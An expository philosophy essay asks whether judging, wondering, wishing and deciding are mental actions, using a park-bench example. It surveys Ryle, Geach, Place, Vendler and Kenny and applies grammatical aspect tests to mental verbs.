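# Are judging, wondering and wishing things we do? Mental acts and the ascription of mental states

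## What is being asked, and the words needed to ask it

Philosophers use "mental act" to mean an occurrence in someone's mental life that happens at a time and has a content. Examples are judging that it is raining, remembering a birthday party and deciding to leave early. Some mental acts look like things a person does, like lifting a box. Others look more like things that happen to a person, or like the moment when a person reaches a result. Some mental verbs, such as "believe", seem to describe a condition the person is in rather than an occurrence. These differences are not obvious from grammar, since "calculate", "notice" and "believe" are all active verbs that take a person as subject. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about how to tell them apart, and about the related question of what it takes for someone to have judged or wished something if nothing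 the person says or does ever shows it.

Both problems come up in an ordinary case. A woman sitting on a park bench wonders whether she locked her front door that morning. She judges that she did not, wishes she had, and decides to go back. Before she moves, a friend phones, annoyed, from outside her house, where the door is locked and there is a parcel to drop off. The woman apologises, stays on the bench, and never mentions her worry to anyone. All four thoughts were silent. Passers-by saw her sit and then talk on the phone, and they would have seen the same if she had been thinking about lunch.

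### Two questions about the bench

What did she do in that minute or two? If she had been adding up her shopping in her head instead, hardly anyone would object to calling that something she did, although it would have been just as silent. It is less clear that wondering, judging, wishing and deciding are also things she did. Deciding is perhaps the likeliest of the four. *Mental Action*, Antonia Peacocke's survey of the field, lists deciding to go to the park among the things that count as mental actions if a person does them intentionally. The wish, by contrast, may have come to her without her doing anything.

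Peacocke cites John McDowell's view that judging is something we freely do and are responsible for, but also points out that people who hold their thinking to a standard of truth are no longer free to think whatever they like. The woman could hardly have judged that the door was locked merely because that would have been more comfortable. It seems she could not judge it *at will*, meaning directly, just because she chose to, without first doing something else or finding new reasons.

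The other question concerns *ascription*, which is saying of someone or something that it has a certain mental state or has performed a certain mental act. We can ask what would make it true that she wondered, judged, wished and decided, and what would give anyone a reason to say so. These are different questions, because the friend with the parcel has no reason to say that the woman wished anything about her door, yet she may still have wished something. If she had said on the phone "I wish I'd locked it", the friend would have had an excellent reason. Philosophers call a sincere first-person statement like this an *avowal*. But the wish was presumably there whether or not she avowed it, since otherwise it would have begun only when she spoke.

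The answer about doing affects the answer about ascription. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* defines *dispositionalism* as the view that having an attitude, such as a belief, is nothing more than having certain dispositions. On this view, it can be true that the woman believed her door was unlocked even though she never acted on the belief. If the phone had not rung, she would have stood up and walked home, and if someone had asked whether she had locked up, she would have said no. A person can have such dispositions while sitting still, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

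Her wondering and deciding are harder to treat this way, because they seem to have happened at particular moments, and a truth about what she would have done is not obviously a truth about something that happened. So it matters a lot how we classify judging. If to judge is only to begin to believe, then explaining what makes it true that she believed explains most of what makes it true that she judged. If judging is a further event that she brought about, then anyone who says she judged needs to explain what that event was, given that it left nothing for others to observe.

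### Acts, actions and the rest of the vocabulary

Much of the confusion comes from the word "act". In its wide sense, an *act* is any datable occurrence in a person's life, whether or not the person brings it about. A hiccup is a bodily act in this sense, and a song that keeps going round in someone's head can be a mental act. In its narrow sense, the word covers only what the person performs, for which *action* is a better term. Raising an arm is a bodily action, and adding 67 and 78, another of Peacocke's examples, is a mental action.

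An argument can begin with the wide sense and end with the narrow one. Someone may grant that the woman's judging was a mental act, meaning only that it happened at a particular moment. An opponent may then conclude that she performed it and could have refrained, which does not follow. Philosophers also differ in how they use the word. In his 1963 theory of the mental "act", Richard Taylor used the wide sense's name for the narrow sense, meaning whatever an agent does, as opposed to whatever happens to the agent.

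Another group of words describes how things take up time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) illustrates the differences with an example about a mountain. Anita's walking uphill is an *activity*, something that goes on over time, is alike in all its parts and has no built-in end. Any stretch of her walking is itself walking, and she could stop anywhere without leaving the walking unfinished. Pondering is a mental activity in this sense. Her getting to the top is an *achievement*, the reaching of a result as opposed to the work that led to it. Noticing a misprint is a mental achievement. Throughout the climb, Anita also knows the shortest way up. Her knowing this is a *state*, a condition that a person is in for a time and that need not involve anything happening. Being sunburnt is also a state, though a bodily one. It makes no sense to ask how long Anita's knowing took,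 or whether she has finished it.

These definitions need qualifying. The encyclopedia treats achievements as always instantaneous, but Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, included successes that last, such as keeping a secret or holding an enemy at bay. "Activity" also has a second, confusing use. When Peacocke contrasts mental activity with mental action, the activity can belong to some part of the mind and not to the whole person. For example, the visual system binds separate features into the representation of one object, and nobody controls this or need even be aware of it. Pondering, however, belongs to the whole person, whatever else turns out to be true of it.

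"Performance" is worse, because two of the most influential writers on the subject gave it meanings that nearly exclude each other. For Ryle, performances are "ways of being occupied", or things a person is busy doing. Anthony Kenny, in 1963, used the word for happenings that come to completion. As Mourelatos noted in *Events, processes, and states* (1978), Zeno Vendler divided this class into achievements and *accomplishments*. An accomplishment, such as climbing a mountain, takes time and has a built-in end. So Ryle's performances include walking about, which Kenny's do not, and Kenny's include finding a lost thimble, which Ryle denied was a performance. The claim that judging is, or is not, a performance therefore means different things depending on whose sense is used.

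A *disposition* is a readiness to act, speak, think or feel in certain ways if certain circumstances arise. Being quick to take offence is a mental disposition. Bruising easily is a similar bodily readiness, but it belongs to the skin and not to the person. Someone can have a mental disposition without having any corresponding thought. In Ryle's example, a careful driver may be ready for a donkey to bolt out of a side street without having thought of donkeys. A driver might also think of the donkey and still not be ready for it. Whether states such as belief are simply dispositions is controversial, and the definition of a state leaves the question open.

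Last, a *propositional attitude* is a mental state or act directed at a content, usually one expressed by a clause beginning with "that", such as believing that the earth moves or hoping that it will rain. A merely bodily condition, such as a sunburn, is not a propositional attitude because it is not about anything. The nearest outward counterparts are things people say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands, because a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. In the bench case, the woman's judgment was false, but her wish had already come true without her knowing it.

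The encyclopedia's list of propositional attitudes includes believing and wishing, but also predicting, which sounds like something a person does on an occasion. Calling something a propositional attitude therefore doesn't settle whether it is an act or a state. A common distinction is between *standing* attitudes and *occurrent* ones, which are active in a person's thought or behaviour at the time. Someone may want for months to propose to a partner but be conscious of wanting to only now and then. The woman on the bench has had a standing belief for years that her house has a front door, while her wish about the lock was occurrent for a few moments.

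### From operations of the mind to mental action

Philosophers wrote about the active mind long before they debated mental action by name. Peacocke finds talk of mental activity in Descartes, Locke, Hume, Kant and others, though much early modern writing concerned what faculties such as sensation and imagination do rather than what the person does. Hobbes came closer in 1651, when he distinguished unguided trains of thought from those that some desire or design regulates. Thomas Reid was clearer than any of them, and used both a wide and a narrow notion of mental activity. *Preliminary*, the first of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), applies the phrase "operations of the mind" to every way of thinking of which we are conscious, including seeing and hearing. Reid argued that all languages express these operations with active verbs, and that this natural judgment should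 stand until someone proves the mind merely passive. (Ryle thought that active verbs had misled nearly everyone except Aristotle.) Three years later, in an essay on the will, Reid identified attention, deliberation and fixed purpose as properly voluntary operations. We can choose what to attend to and for how long, although grief or pain may pull our attention back. Fixed purpose fits less well, because Reid called it an act of will but allowed that a purpose such as following a profession may last a lifetime, which makes it look more like a state than an act.

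By the middle of the twentieth century many philosophers had grown suspicious of inner acts. Wittgenstein suggested that neither meaning something nor understanding it could be just a mental process. Some readers took this to rule out mental actions, which others vehemently denied. Ryle argued that many mental verbs do not stand for hidden performances. In 1959 Stuart Hampshire called mental action "shadowy and parasitic"; on his view, silently assenting to a claim is an inhibited version of asserting it aloud. As late as 1978 Irving Thalberg held that there were no good criteria for classing mental events as actions or as something else. Taylor and others had already taken the opposite view. In 1969 P. T. Geach treated thinking as a basic action, one that a person does without doing anything else as a means to it, and in 1974 Hugh McCann argued that no action of any kind would be possible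 without a basic mental action of willing. Monographs and collections followed, and by the time of Peacocke's survey the reality of mental action was no longer controversial, though its extent still was. Galen Strawson had argued in 2003 that the most anyone does in thinking is to set the mind to a topic and wait for content to come. If that is right, the woman on the bench at most turned her mind to the door, and the judgment, the wish and perhaps even the decision came to her.

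## Ryle's case that judging and inferring are not performances

Ryle had doubts about mental doings half a century before Galen Strawson, but his doubts covered a different range of cases. He accepted that pondering, calculating and talking to oneself are things people do, but denied that seeing, judging, inferring and concluding are further things of the same kind. *The Concept of Mind* contains two arguments for this. The first compares the verbs "see", "deduce" and "solve" with "win" and "arrive". The second is that the nouns "judgment" and "inference" apply to finished pieces of reasoning, and that philosophers had mistaken them for names of events in the reasoner's life.

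### Running and winning

Ryle called verbs such as "run", "treat", "hunt" and "look" *task verbs*, because they describe what a person is busy doing. He called "win", "heal", "find" and "see" *achievement verbs*, which report how things turned out. When a runner won a race, winning was not a second thing she was doing while she ran. Ryle said that achievement verbs belong to the referee's vocabulary, not the player's, and he included "deduce", "prove", "solve" and "conclude" among them.

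Ryle thought philosophers had created mysteries by overlooking this. Someone who spots a hawk finds the hawk but nothing that corresponds to "my seeing of the hawk", so seeing came to look like a strangely transparent process. Other philosophers noticed that nobody can know what is false or see what is not there, and credited people with a power that never errs. Ryle replied that, by the same reasoning, some marksmen would be temporarily infallible, since nobody can hit the bull's-eye and miss it.

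Part of Ryle's case is that success depends on more than the person who succeeds. For a runner to win, her rivals have to finish after her. For a mathematician to prove a theorem, the theorem has to be true and follow from the premises. It therefore always makes sense to attribute a success partly to luck, as when a random jolt repairs a clock. Ryle inferred that an achievement is not an act. Except in lucky cases, it is the fact that some act had a certain result.

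The premise is true, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Kicking is one of Ryle's own examples of a familiar act, and nobody can kick a ball unless the ball is where the foot goes. If dependence on the world stopped something from being an act, hardly anything we do with our bodies would be an act. The premise also doesn't apply to judging. The woman on the bench judged that her door was unlocked even though she was wrong, whereas she could not have proved a false theorem.

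Ryle added that people can usually say without research what they have been trying to do, but not always whether they have managed it. A proofreader knows she has been looking for misprints, but if she claims to have seen one and the word turns out to be correct, she has to withdraw the claim. By this test, judging looks more like a task than an achievement. The woman knows what she judged without going home to inspect the lock, though she would have to inspect it to find out whether she was right.

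The evidence from adverbs is harder to assess. We can say that an archer aimed in vain, but not that she hit the target in vain. A birdwatcher can scan a hedgerow systematically but cannot see a nest systematically. Ryle claimed that "carefully", "attentively" and similar adverbs cannot modify "discover", "prove", "solve" or "see", any more than they can modify "arrive", "repair" or "buy". This is wrong for some of these verbs. People repair clocks carefully, and "she proved it carefully" sounds normal.

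Ryle had a possible answer, because he allowed that we often borrow an achievement verb to describe the task when success is likely. A doctor may boast that he is curing a patient who in the end does not recover. But "she proved it carefully" doesn't describe the task alone, because if a colleague finds a flaw in the argument, we take the statement back and say that she only tried to prove it. "Prove" here covers both the careful work and its success, which makes it one of Vendler's accomplishments.

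"Conclude" raises a different problem. "She reluctantly concluded that the firm would fail" and "he hastily concluded that she was lying" are both good English. A defender of Ryle could say that "hastily" describes the inquiry, which was too short, and that "reluctantly" describes how the woman felt about the result. That may be right, but then the adverbs can't settle whether concluding is a performance, because the two sides disagree about whether they describe the concluding itself or something associated with it.

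Ryle also thought that "seeing", "concluding" and "checkmating" could not answer the question "What are you doing?" Ullin Place, a largely sympathetic critic who had argued in 1956 that consciousness is a process in the brain, restated the point in linguists' terms in *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999). Activity verbs take the continuous aspect, as in "Jane is swimming". Achievement verbs take only the punctual aspect, which marks an isolated, instantaneous event. But one of Place's examples of the punctual aspect is "Joe struck his fist on the table", and striking the table is something Joe did. Ryle's question shows at most that concluding does not go on for a while. "She concluded that he was lying" is still a natural answer to "And what did she do then?"

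Place thought that Ryle's notion of an achievement verb conflated two distinctions. One is between verbs for instantaneous events and verbs for things that last. The other is between success verbs, which apply only if the person gets it right, and neutral verbs, which apply either way. "Know" and "understand" are success verbs for lasting states, whereas "decide" is a neutral verb for an instantaneous event. "Judge", in the sense of coming to a view, seems to belong with "decide". Much of the force of Ryle's comparison comes from cases of success, such as the theorem and the bull's-eye, and without them he has shown only that judging takes no time.

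That would not show that judging never happens. Ryle himself called achievement words "genuine episodic words", since a player scores a goal at a particular moment. A goal is an event, whether or not scoring it counts as a performance in his sense. He also said the point of his comparison was mainly negative, and warned that arriving at a conclusion is not in every respect like arriving in Paris.

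### Verdicts, paths and John Doe's breakfast

Ryle discusses judging directly in the chapter on the intellect, starting from two uses of the word "thought". The word can refer to the work of thinking, which may be hard, protracted or interrupted, or to the result of that work, which may be true, false or unpublished. Ryle complained that theorists of knowledge describe the work in words that fit only the results. They find premises and conclusions in a published treatise and suppose that its author must have gone through a matching series of inner acts, first grasping the premises and then passing to the conclusion.

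Ryle compared this to a mistake about a farmer's path. The farmer can saunter along the path once it exists, but he could not make it by sauntering. He had to dig, fetch gravel and drain the ground. In the same way, Euclid could go through his proofs with ease once he had them. It doesn't follow that he discovered them by going through the same steps in the same order, and anyone who has tried to prove something will find that unlikely.

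Ryle then asked where in a detective's work we should look for judgments. While investigating the murder of a squire, the detective asks himself whether the gamekeeper did it, and may say tentatively that it might have been the gamekeeper. He judges that the gamekeeper killed the squire only when he has the answer and puts it into words, not when he asks the question or makes the tentative suggestion. He makes the judgment again whenever he tells the reporters or Scotland Yard. Ryle imagined an opponent who concedes that trials end in verdicts and do not consist of them, but who still hopes to show that inferring is a performance.

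The remark about trials is true, but a verdict is an odd example for showing that judging is not something people do. A jury returns its verdict at a particular time, and we may blame the jurors if it is perverse. Courts also make rulings during a trial, for instance about which evidence the jury may hear. Ryle similarly accepted that the detective may settle smaller questions along the way. The comparison therefore shows that thinking something out doesn't consist entirely of judgments, but the final judgment and any earlier ones could still be acts.

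Ryle accepted that people perform intellectual acts. If someone says or writes "this, therefore that", knowing that she is entitled to say so, her saying it in that frame of mind is "a mental, indeed an intellectual act". He objected to the idea of a further act behind the saying, and he had a good argument against one version of it, on which a sentence has its meaning because a corresponding thought accompanies it. When theorists try to describe this thought, they usually end up describing the same sentence spoken silently, and the meaning of the silent sentence needs explaining too.

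Ryle held that speaking with understanding is one activity done in a certain way, just as driving carefully is not driving and also doing something else. Jackson (2019), in *Gilbert Ryle's adverbialism*, extends this reading to Ryle's whole concept of action, so that an action is bodily behaviour performed in a certain mode, style or manner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* traces the suspicion behind this account to 1932, when Ryle argued that mistaken doctrines about judgment and concepts arise because people assume that "the meaning of this word" must refer to something, as "our village policeman" refers to a policeman.

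The argument against silent duplicates is persuasive, but only against the view that a judgment is an inner sentence that gives the outer one its meaning. Someone can suddenly realize that she has left her keys behind without putting it into words, aloud or silently, and the argument doesn't rule out calling that a judgment.

Ryle's best-known way of making hidden acts look absurd was to ask a series of questions about an ordinary man, John Doe. How many cognitive acts did he perform before breakfast? Were they tiring? Did he pass from his premises to his conclusion cautiously or recklessly, and did the breakfast bell stop him halfway? John Doe doesn't know how to answer, though he easily answers such questions about the incidents he does report. The argument assumes that if judging and inferring were incidents in his life, he could answer these questions about them too.

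This premise is too strong. John Doe can't say how many times he blinked before breakfast either, or how many things he noticed, yet he must have done both. Some of the questions are baffling only because of their jargon. He may have no idea what we want if we ask when he last formed a judgment, but if we ask when he realised that he had left his wallet at home, he may well say that he realised it on the bus. The questions about dawdling and stopping halfway serve Ryle better, because they do seem senseless when asked about judging. But they suit only things that take time, and nobody could dawdle over judging if it is instantaneous.

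Ryle knew of this reply and thought it "the wrong sort of story". We can ask how many minutes a race lasted, but it makes no sense to ask how many minutes the winning took. The runners race until one of them reaches the tape, and from then on there is a winner, but the moment of winning is neither long nor short. Ryle thought the same was true of reaching a conclusion, which he compared to becoming the owner of some property after long or short negotiations. He held that it is "not a passage at all" from premises to conclusion, not even a very quick one.

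This objection seems right against the picture of inferring as a journey at lightning speed. It is much weaker against someone who claims only that she came to a conclusion at a particular moment. A house also changes owners at a particular moment. The change takes no time, but people still bring it about, usually by signing something.

Some conclusions do not arrive at any particular moment, which is a stronger reason to doubt that there are datable acts. The detective may already have had the gamekeeper in mind, and the loopholes in the evidence may have shrunk over several days until none remained. Ryle thought that everyone's first encounter with Euclid's first theorem was like this, and that people often come to see the force of a new argument gradually rather than all at once. He also pointed out that someone can make a discovery only once but can draw the same inference many times.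 The detective may draw his inference several times for a slow-witted superior and then again in court, so "inferring" can't simply be a name for the moment of discovery.

So a person can come to hold a view without any single act of judging it to be true. But the woman on the bench had not spent days weighing evidence about her door. She was wondering whether she had locked it, and shortly afterwards she thought that she had not. Ryle's gradual cases are no reason to deny that she judged this at a particular moment.

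### Geach on actual differences

In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach disagreed with Ryle. He thought it uncontroversial that mental acts, in his sense of the phrase, occur, and he held that there are episodic acts of judgment as well as the dispositions we call beliefs. He agreed with Ryle that it would be wrong to ask how long an act of judging goes on, but he did not conclude that there is no such act.

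Geach's main target was Ryle's treatment of statements that are only partly about what is happening. Ryle's example was a migrating bird. When we say that a bird is migrating, we mean more than that it is flying towards Africa, but the bird need not be doing two things. The additional part concerns what the bird would do under certain conditions. Ryle called such statements "semi-hypothetical", and he gave a similar account of people who have their minds on what they are doing. They are doing the thing, and they are ready to do other things if the occasion arises. Geach took this to be Ryle's view of reports of mental acts in general, and he rejected the idea that such reports are really conditional statements about overt behaviour.

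A second woman on the next bench might sit just as still as the first while thinking about lunch. On the theory that Geach attacked, the women differ in that certain conditional statements are true of one and not of the other. For example, if someone asked the first woman about her door, she would say that it was unlocked. Geach objected that this turned an actual difference into a merely hypothetical one. In a passage that Place quotes, Geach wrote that a physicist would be "merely impatient" with anyone who treated magnetised iron in this way. The physicist assumes that magnetised and unmagnetised iron already differ before anyone brings a compass near them, and tries to find out how.

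Place thought the complaint about iron was largely unfair, because Ryle wanted to say what statements about dispositions mean and had no need to answer the scientific question of what explains the dispositions. Geach had also compared Ryle's explanation that a glass broke because it was brittle to the one given by Molière's doctor, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep. Place replied that the doctor is trying to explain a general tendency by renaming it, whereas Ryle was explaining a particular breakage by bringing it under a general rule, which is not an empty explanation.

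But Ryle apparently went further in conversation. The philosopher C. B. Martin told Place that he had discussed the question with Ryle in 1953, and that Ryle had endorsed their colleague Henry Price's view that some mental dispositions might be ultimate, with no underlying difference to explain them. Geach's reply to such claims was that scientists regularly look for existing differences and find them, and that it would be strange to put all their success down to luck. Place called this reply devastating, and it is hard to disagree. If two people have behaved alike so far but would now answer the same question differently, they must already differ in some way.

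Geach also complained that conditionals about what would have happened are poorly understood, so translating plain statements into them clarifies nothing. Place admitted that forty years later philosophers were no nearer to working out the logic of these conditionals, but he still thought Ryle tells us something when he says that a brittle glass would have shattered if it had hit a hard floor. Place did side with Geach against Ryle's description of such conditionals as "inference tickets", which entitle us to infer one statement from another. Geach had objected that when rubber begins to lose its elasticity, the change is in the rubber, not in a ticket.

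Place thought that Geach missed his target when he objected that not all psychological statements are hypothetical, because Ryle had already conceded it. Ryle's passages about the detective also allow for an actual occurrence. When the detective tells his superior that the gamekeeper did it, he is saying something, and conditionals come in only to explain what it is for him to say it with his mind on it. Geach's objection is more serious when nobody says anything. If the woman on the bench said nothing even to herself, Ryle has no actual occurrence to point to and might fall back on what she would have said. But those conditionals may have stayed true for the rest of the afternoon, while she judged at one moment. Geach seems to be right that to report her judging is to report something that happened then.

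### What Rodin's Thinker is doing

Ryle began to work on thinking in earnest the year after *The Concept of Mind* (1949) appeared, and was still working on it twenty years later, according to *A Peg for Some Thoughts*, a chapter in the collection *Ryle on Mind and Language*. He kept returning to the example of Rodin's statue *Le Penseur*, the Thinker, a seated man with his chin on his hand who is plainly hard at work yet is doing nothing we could point to. When the broadcaster Bryan Magee asked whether the work would lead to a book, Ryle compared what he had collected to a hat, a cap, a mackintosh and a scarf.

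The most developed version we have of his answer is a late lecture, "Courses of Action or the Uncatchableness of Mental Acts". Ryle prepared it two years before his death in 1976, and it came out only long afterwards. Khashaba (2006), in *WHERE IS I?*, quotes it at length to criticise it. Ryle begins with a boy who takes photographs at a zoo. The boy photographs a lion, a wolf and an otter, but when he follows a sign marked "Mammals", he looks in vain for a mammal to photograph as well. He also sees notices that say "Danger", but he can't photograph danger either. Ryle suggests that people who try to catch themselves in the act of thinking are making a similar mistake.

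The explanation relies on a distinction between an action and what Ryle called a "course of action". Eating a piece of toast and whistling to a puppy are actions. Dieting and training a puppy are courses of action, which a person carries out by doing many different things for a single purpose. A photograph can show someone eating toast, but it can't show that she is dieting. A course of action may even consist largely of not doing things, as waiting for a train does. Ryle proposed that pondering is a course of action, like dieting, exploring and training a puppy. The Thinker tries one thing after another to solve his problem, and none of these steps is itself the thinking.

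This is a better account of pondering than anything in the earlier book. It makes pondering something the Thinker himself does, for a purpose and over time. It also explains why he could not find his pondering by looking for one special inner event, and why someone watching his behaviour at any given moment would not find it.

Khashaba raised two objections. The first is that Ryle admitted there are no rules for what counts as a single action. Even drinking coffee involves stretching out an arm, lifting the cup, sipping and swallowing, and Khashaba thought this virtually destroyed the distinction. That goes too far, since we can tell dieting from eating toast even if nobody can say how many actions it takes to eat a slice. His second, more interesting objection is that a film of an explorer would show her walking, climbing and drawing maps, but these belong to one exploration only because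 of an idea in her mind. Khashaba also claimed that the mind is real but does not exist, which few readers will want to accept, but the objection doesn't depend on that claim. Something has to make the separate steps parts of one undertaking, and the obvious candidate is the person's intention, which is itself a mental state.

The comparison with puppy-training has another weakness. We can see the trainer's individual steps, such as whistling and handing out biscuits, but the Thinker sits still. If his steps are silent words or pictures in his mind's eye, he can notice those, even if he can't notice the pondering as a whole. Ryle would have accepted this, since he never denied that people talk to themselves silently. But then a course of silent thought does contain inner events, and we can ask what they are.

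Place had already raised a question of this kind about attention in 1954. Ryle thought that driving with attention is mainly a matter of being ready to react properly to whatever turns up. Place objected that a learner can pay close attention and still have no idea how to react, and that a skilled player will miss the ball if he attends to the muscles in his arm instead. He concluded that attending, watching and listening involve an internal process that people can describe while it is going on. He thought that Ryle had persistently avoided the question of what these "curious occurrences within ourselves" are. He still thought Ryle was largely right about beliefs, motives and most other mental concepts, and he regarded his own criticism as fairly minor.

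Place also agreed with Brian Medlin, who had accused Ryle in 1967 of confusing questions about our concepts with questions about what there is. Some of the arguments about judging are open to this charge. Ryle may be right that "judgment" is a word for reviewers of theories and not for biographers, but how we use the word doesn't settle whether anything happened on the bench when the woman stopped wondering about her door. The later account of pondering doesn't settle this either. On that account, the Thinker is doing something as he works towards an answer, but the arrival of the answer may be one more thing he does or only the result of what he has been doing.

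## Grammatical tests for sorting mental verbs

Ryle used his grammatical tests one at a time, wherever they helped an argument. Zeno Vendler, in "Verbs and Times" (1957), and Anthony Kenny, in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), turned similar observations into general schemes for classifying verbs. Both schemes rely on *aspect*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) distinguishes from tense. Tense locates an occurrence in time, while aspect concerns its internal structure, such as whether it is complete or still going on. "He was building a house" and "he built a house" are both in the past tense, but only the second implies that he finished it.

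### Vendler's four classes and Kenny's three

Filip (2021), in *Lexical Aspect (Aktionsart)*, explains that Vendler thought two tests were enough to separate his four classes of verbs. The first is whether a verb takes the continuous tense, as in "Kim is running". The second is whether we can add a phrase such as "for an hour". "Run" passes both tests, so it is an activity verb. "Draw a circle" takes the continuous tense, but "Sam drew a circle for an hour" sounds wrong, so it is an accomplishment. "Believe" passes only the second test, since people believe things for years but "John is believing that the earth is flat" is odd, so it is a state verb. "Spot", as in spotting a friend in a crowd, fails both tests and is an achievement verb.

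The first test is based on the idea that the continuous tense suits things that happen in successive phases. The second shows whether what the verb describes has a built-in end. *Verbs, Times and Objects*, a study of Vendler's paper, illustrates the difference with writing a letter and running. Someone who writes a letter in an hour has not written it in any shorter part of that hour, whereas running, like Anita's walking, is the same in every part.

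The claim about running is not quite true of very small parts. *The Event Structure of Attitudes* (Özyıldız 2021) gives the example of bottling kombucha, where tipping the jar is part of the bottling but isn't itself bottling. Half a second of pondering may likewise contain nothing we would call pondering, so the parts of pondering are themselves pondering only down to a certain length. By contrast, if Anna knows Italian throughout a period, she knows it during every part of that period, however short.

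Kenny had only three classes, because his performances include both accomplishments and achievements. His rules concern what a sentence in the continuous tense implies. With an activity verb, "is V-ing" implies "has V-ed", so if a woman is pondering an offer, she has already pondered it. With a performance verb, "is V-ing" implies "has not yet V-ed", so if she is calculating the total, she has not yet calculated it. State verbs have no genuine continuous tense, so the rules don't apply to them.

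The idea goes back to Aristotle. Penner, in *Verbs and the identity of actions*, contrasts "I am enjoying myself", which entails "I have enjoyed myself", with "I am learning", which entails "I have not learned". Penner adds that "I have enjoyed myself" must not be taken to imply that the enjoyment is over. Kenny's other rule needs a similar qualification, since someone who is walking to the library may have walked there yesterday and has only not yet completed today's walk.

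### The tests and what they detect

Philosophers and linguists have added several tests to Vendler's original two. The first is still whether the verb takes the continuous tense, which is meant to detect whether something is going on. The next is whether it takes "for an hour" or "in an hour", which is meant to detect a built-in end. We ponder for an hour but calculate a total in an hour. Filip warns that "in" can also measure a delay. "Sally knew the answer in five seconds" means that five seconds passed before she knew it, not that knowing is a process with an end.

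Another test for whether a verb implies an endpoint uses "stop" and "finish". A woman who stops pondering an offer has pondered it, but if she stops calculating a total halfway, she has not calculated it. She can finish calculating the total, whereas there is no particular point at which she would finish pondering the offer. "Stop" alone is not much use for identifying processes, because people also stop believing things.

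The command test is meant to pick out things a person can do when told to. "Run!" is a normal command, but "Know Italian!" is not. *Event Classes*, a university teaching page, rules out commands with achievement verbs as well as state verbs, which is too strict. "Find my glasses!" is a good command even though finding is an achievement, presumably because the hearer can start looking. Some state verbs can also appear in commands. Özyıldız mentions the Greek maxim "Know thyself", but notes that "Go know yourself!" sounds wrong, unlike "Go run!"

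The adverbs "carefully" and "reluctantly", which Ryle's opponents can also use, are meant to show that a person has some control over what happens. But care requires a process that can go well or badly along the way, while reluctance requires only that the person would have preferred something else. "In order to" tests for a purpose, as in "she calculated the total in order to check the bill". This test is easy to misapply because the purpose may belong to a different verb from the one being tested. If she decided to leave in order to catch a train, catching the train was her purpose in leaving, not in deciding.

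The last test is Ryle's question, "What are you doing?" Vendler used it to introduce the continuous tense, pointing out that "I am walking" answers it and "I am knowing" does not. The question therefore tests both whether something is going on and whether the person is doing it.

### Eight mental verbs

Most speakers of English would probably accept or reject the eight verbs roughly as follows, although some of the judgments are debatable.

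| Verb phrase | Continuous tense | "For" or "in" an hour | "Stop" or "finish" | Command | "Carefully" or "reluctantly" | "In order to" | "What are you doing?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calculate the total | yes | in | both | yes | both | yes | yes |
| ponder the offer | yes | for | stop | yes | both | yes | yes |
| wonder whether it will rain | yes | for | stop | odd | neither | odd | yes |
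| judge that it is safe | odd | in (delay) | neither | odd | reluctantly | odd | no |
| decide to leave | odd | in (delay) | neither | odd | reluctantly | unclear | no |
| believe that it is safe | odd | for | stop | odd | reluctantly | odd | no |
| intend to leave | idiomatic | for | stop | odd | neither | unclear | no |
| wish it would rain | yes | for | stop | odd | neither | odd | doubtful |

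"Calculate" behaves just like an accomplishment verb, and "ponder" just like an activity verb. Both pass all the tests of control or purpose. "Believe" behaves like a state verb, except that someone can reluctantly believe a story. The purpose test also has a famous exception, since Anselm wrote in the eleventh century that he believed in order to understand.

The tests give conflicting results for "wonder". It takes the continuous tense and "for an hour", and "I'm wondering whether it will rain" is a reasonable answer to "What are you doing?" But hardly anyone would order a person to wonder this, or say that a person wondered it carefully. The first three tests group wondering with pondering, while the others make it look less like something a person sets out to do.

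A further difficulty is that "wonder" resembles "believe" in the simple present. An activity verb in that tense normally describes a habit, so "She ponders the offer" is an odd way to report what she is doing now, outside a novel or a stage direction. But "I wonder whether it will rain" reports what is on my mind now, just as "I believe that it will rain" reports what I believe now. Özyıldız notes that "wonder" differs here from "think" followed by a question, since "Anna is thinking whether she should invite Brian" is fine but "Anna thinks whether she should invite Brian" is hardly English.

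Kenny held that when state verbs seem to take the continuous tense, as in "I am hoping" and "I am intending", the forms are idioms, not genuine continuous tenses. His test, which Özyıldız quotes, is whether the continuous form is true exactly when the simple form is. "I am intending to leave on Friday" passes because it is true whenever "I intend to leave on Friday" is, even if I'm buying shoes and not thinking about Friday. So we can still class "intend" as a state verb.

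Kenny's explanation does not cover "I was wishing you were here", though the sentence looks like another idiom of the same kind, because the continuous form of "wish" or "wonder" can pick out the occurrent attitude and leave out the standing one. Suppose a man has wished for years that he had learned the piano. While he is buying shoes, it is true that he wishes this, but not that he is wishing it, unless the thought has come into his mind. The same goes for someone who has wondered since childhood whether there is life on other planets. When we say that the woman on the bench was wishing she had locked her door, we are reporting something that went on in her for a moment or two.

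Not every continuous tense reports something going on in this way. Özyıldız points out that "I was wondering whether Alice was going to be at the party" is often an indirect way to ask whether Alice will be there. "I was thinking whether Alice was going to be at the party" cannot be used to ask this. Turkish has a similar contrast, since a speaker can politely ask for someone's name with the verb for wondering but not with the verb for thinking. If a colleague says "I was wondering whether you could help", her use of the continuous tense is not evidence that she has spent any time wondering.

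"Decide" raises a different problem, because the result depends on what follows the verb. "She is deciding to leave" is odd, but "she is deciding whether to leave" is natural, and it implies that she has not yet decided. By Kenny's rule, deciding is therefore a performance. Vendler's scheme suggests a more exact description. According to *Verbs, Times and Objects*, a sentence with an achievement verb in the continuous tense can be rephrased to describe a process leading up to the achievement. A train that is stopping for a quarter of a mile is braking to a standstill. Similarly, a woman who is deciding whether to leave is deliberating, and the decision will end her deliberation. "I'm deciding what to eat" is a good answer to "What are you doing?", but it describes deliberating, so it doesn't tell us whether the decision itself will be something the speaker does.

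### Verbs and their uses

In *Events, processes, and states*, Alexander Mourelatos argued that these schemes classify the wrong things, because the classes apply to what we say with a verb on a given occasion, not to the verb as a dictionary entry. For example, a woman can judge a flower show carefully, for two hours, to earn a fee, but these descriptions don't apply to her judging that the dahlias are past their best. So we can't prove that judging is an action by pointing to the flower show.

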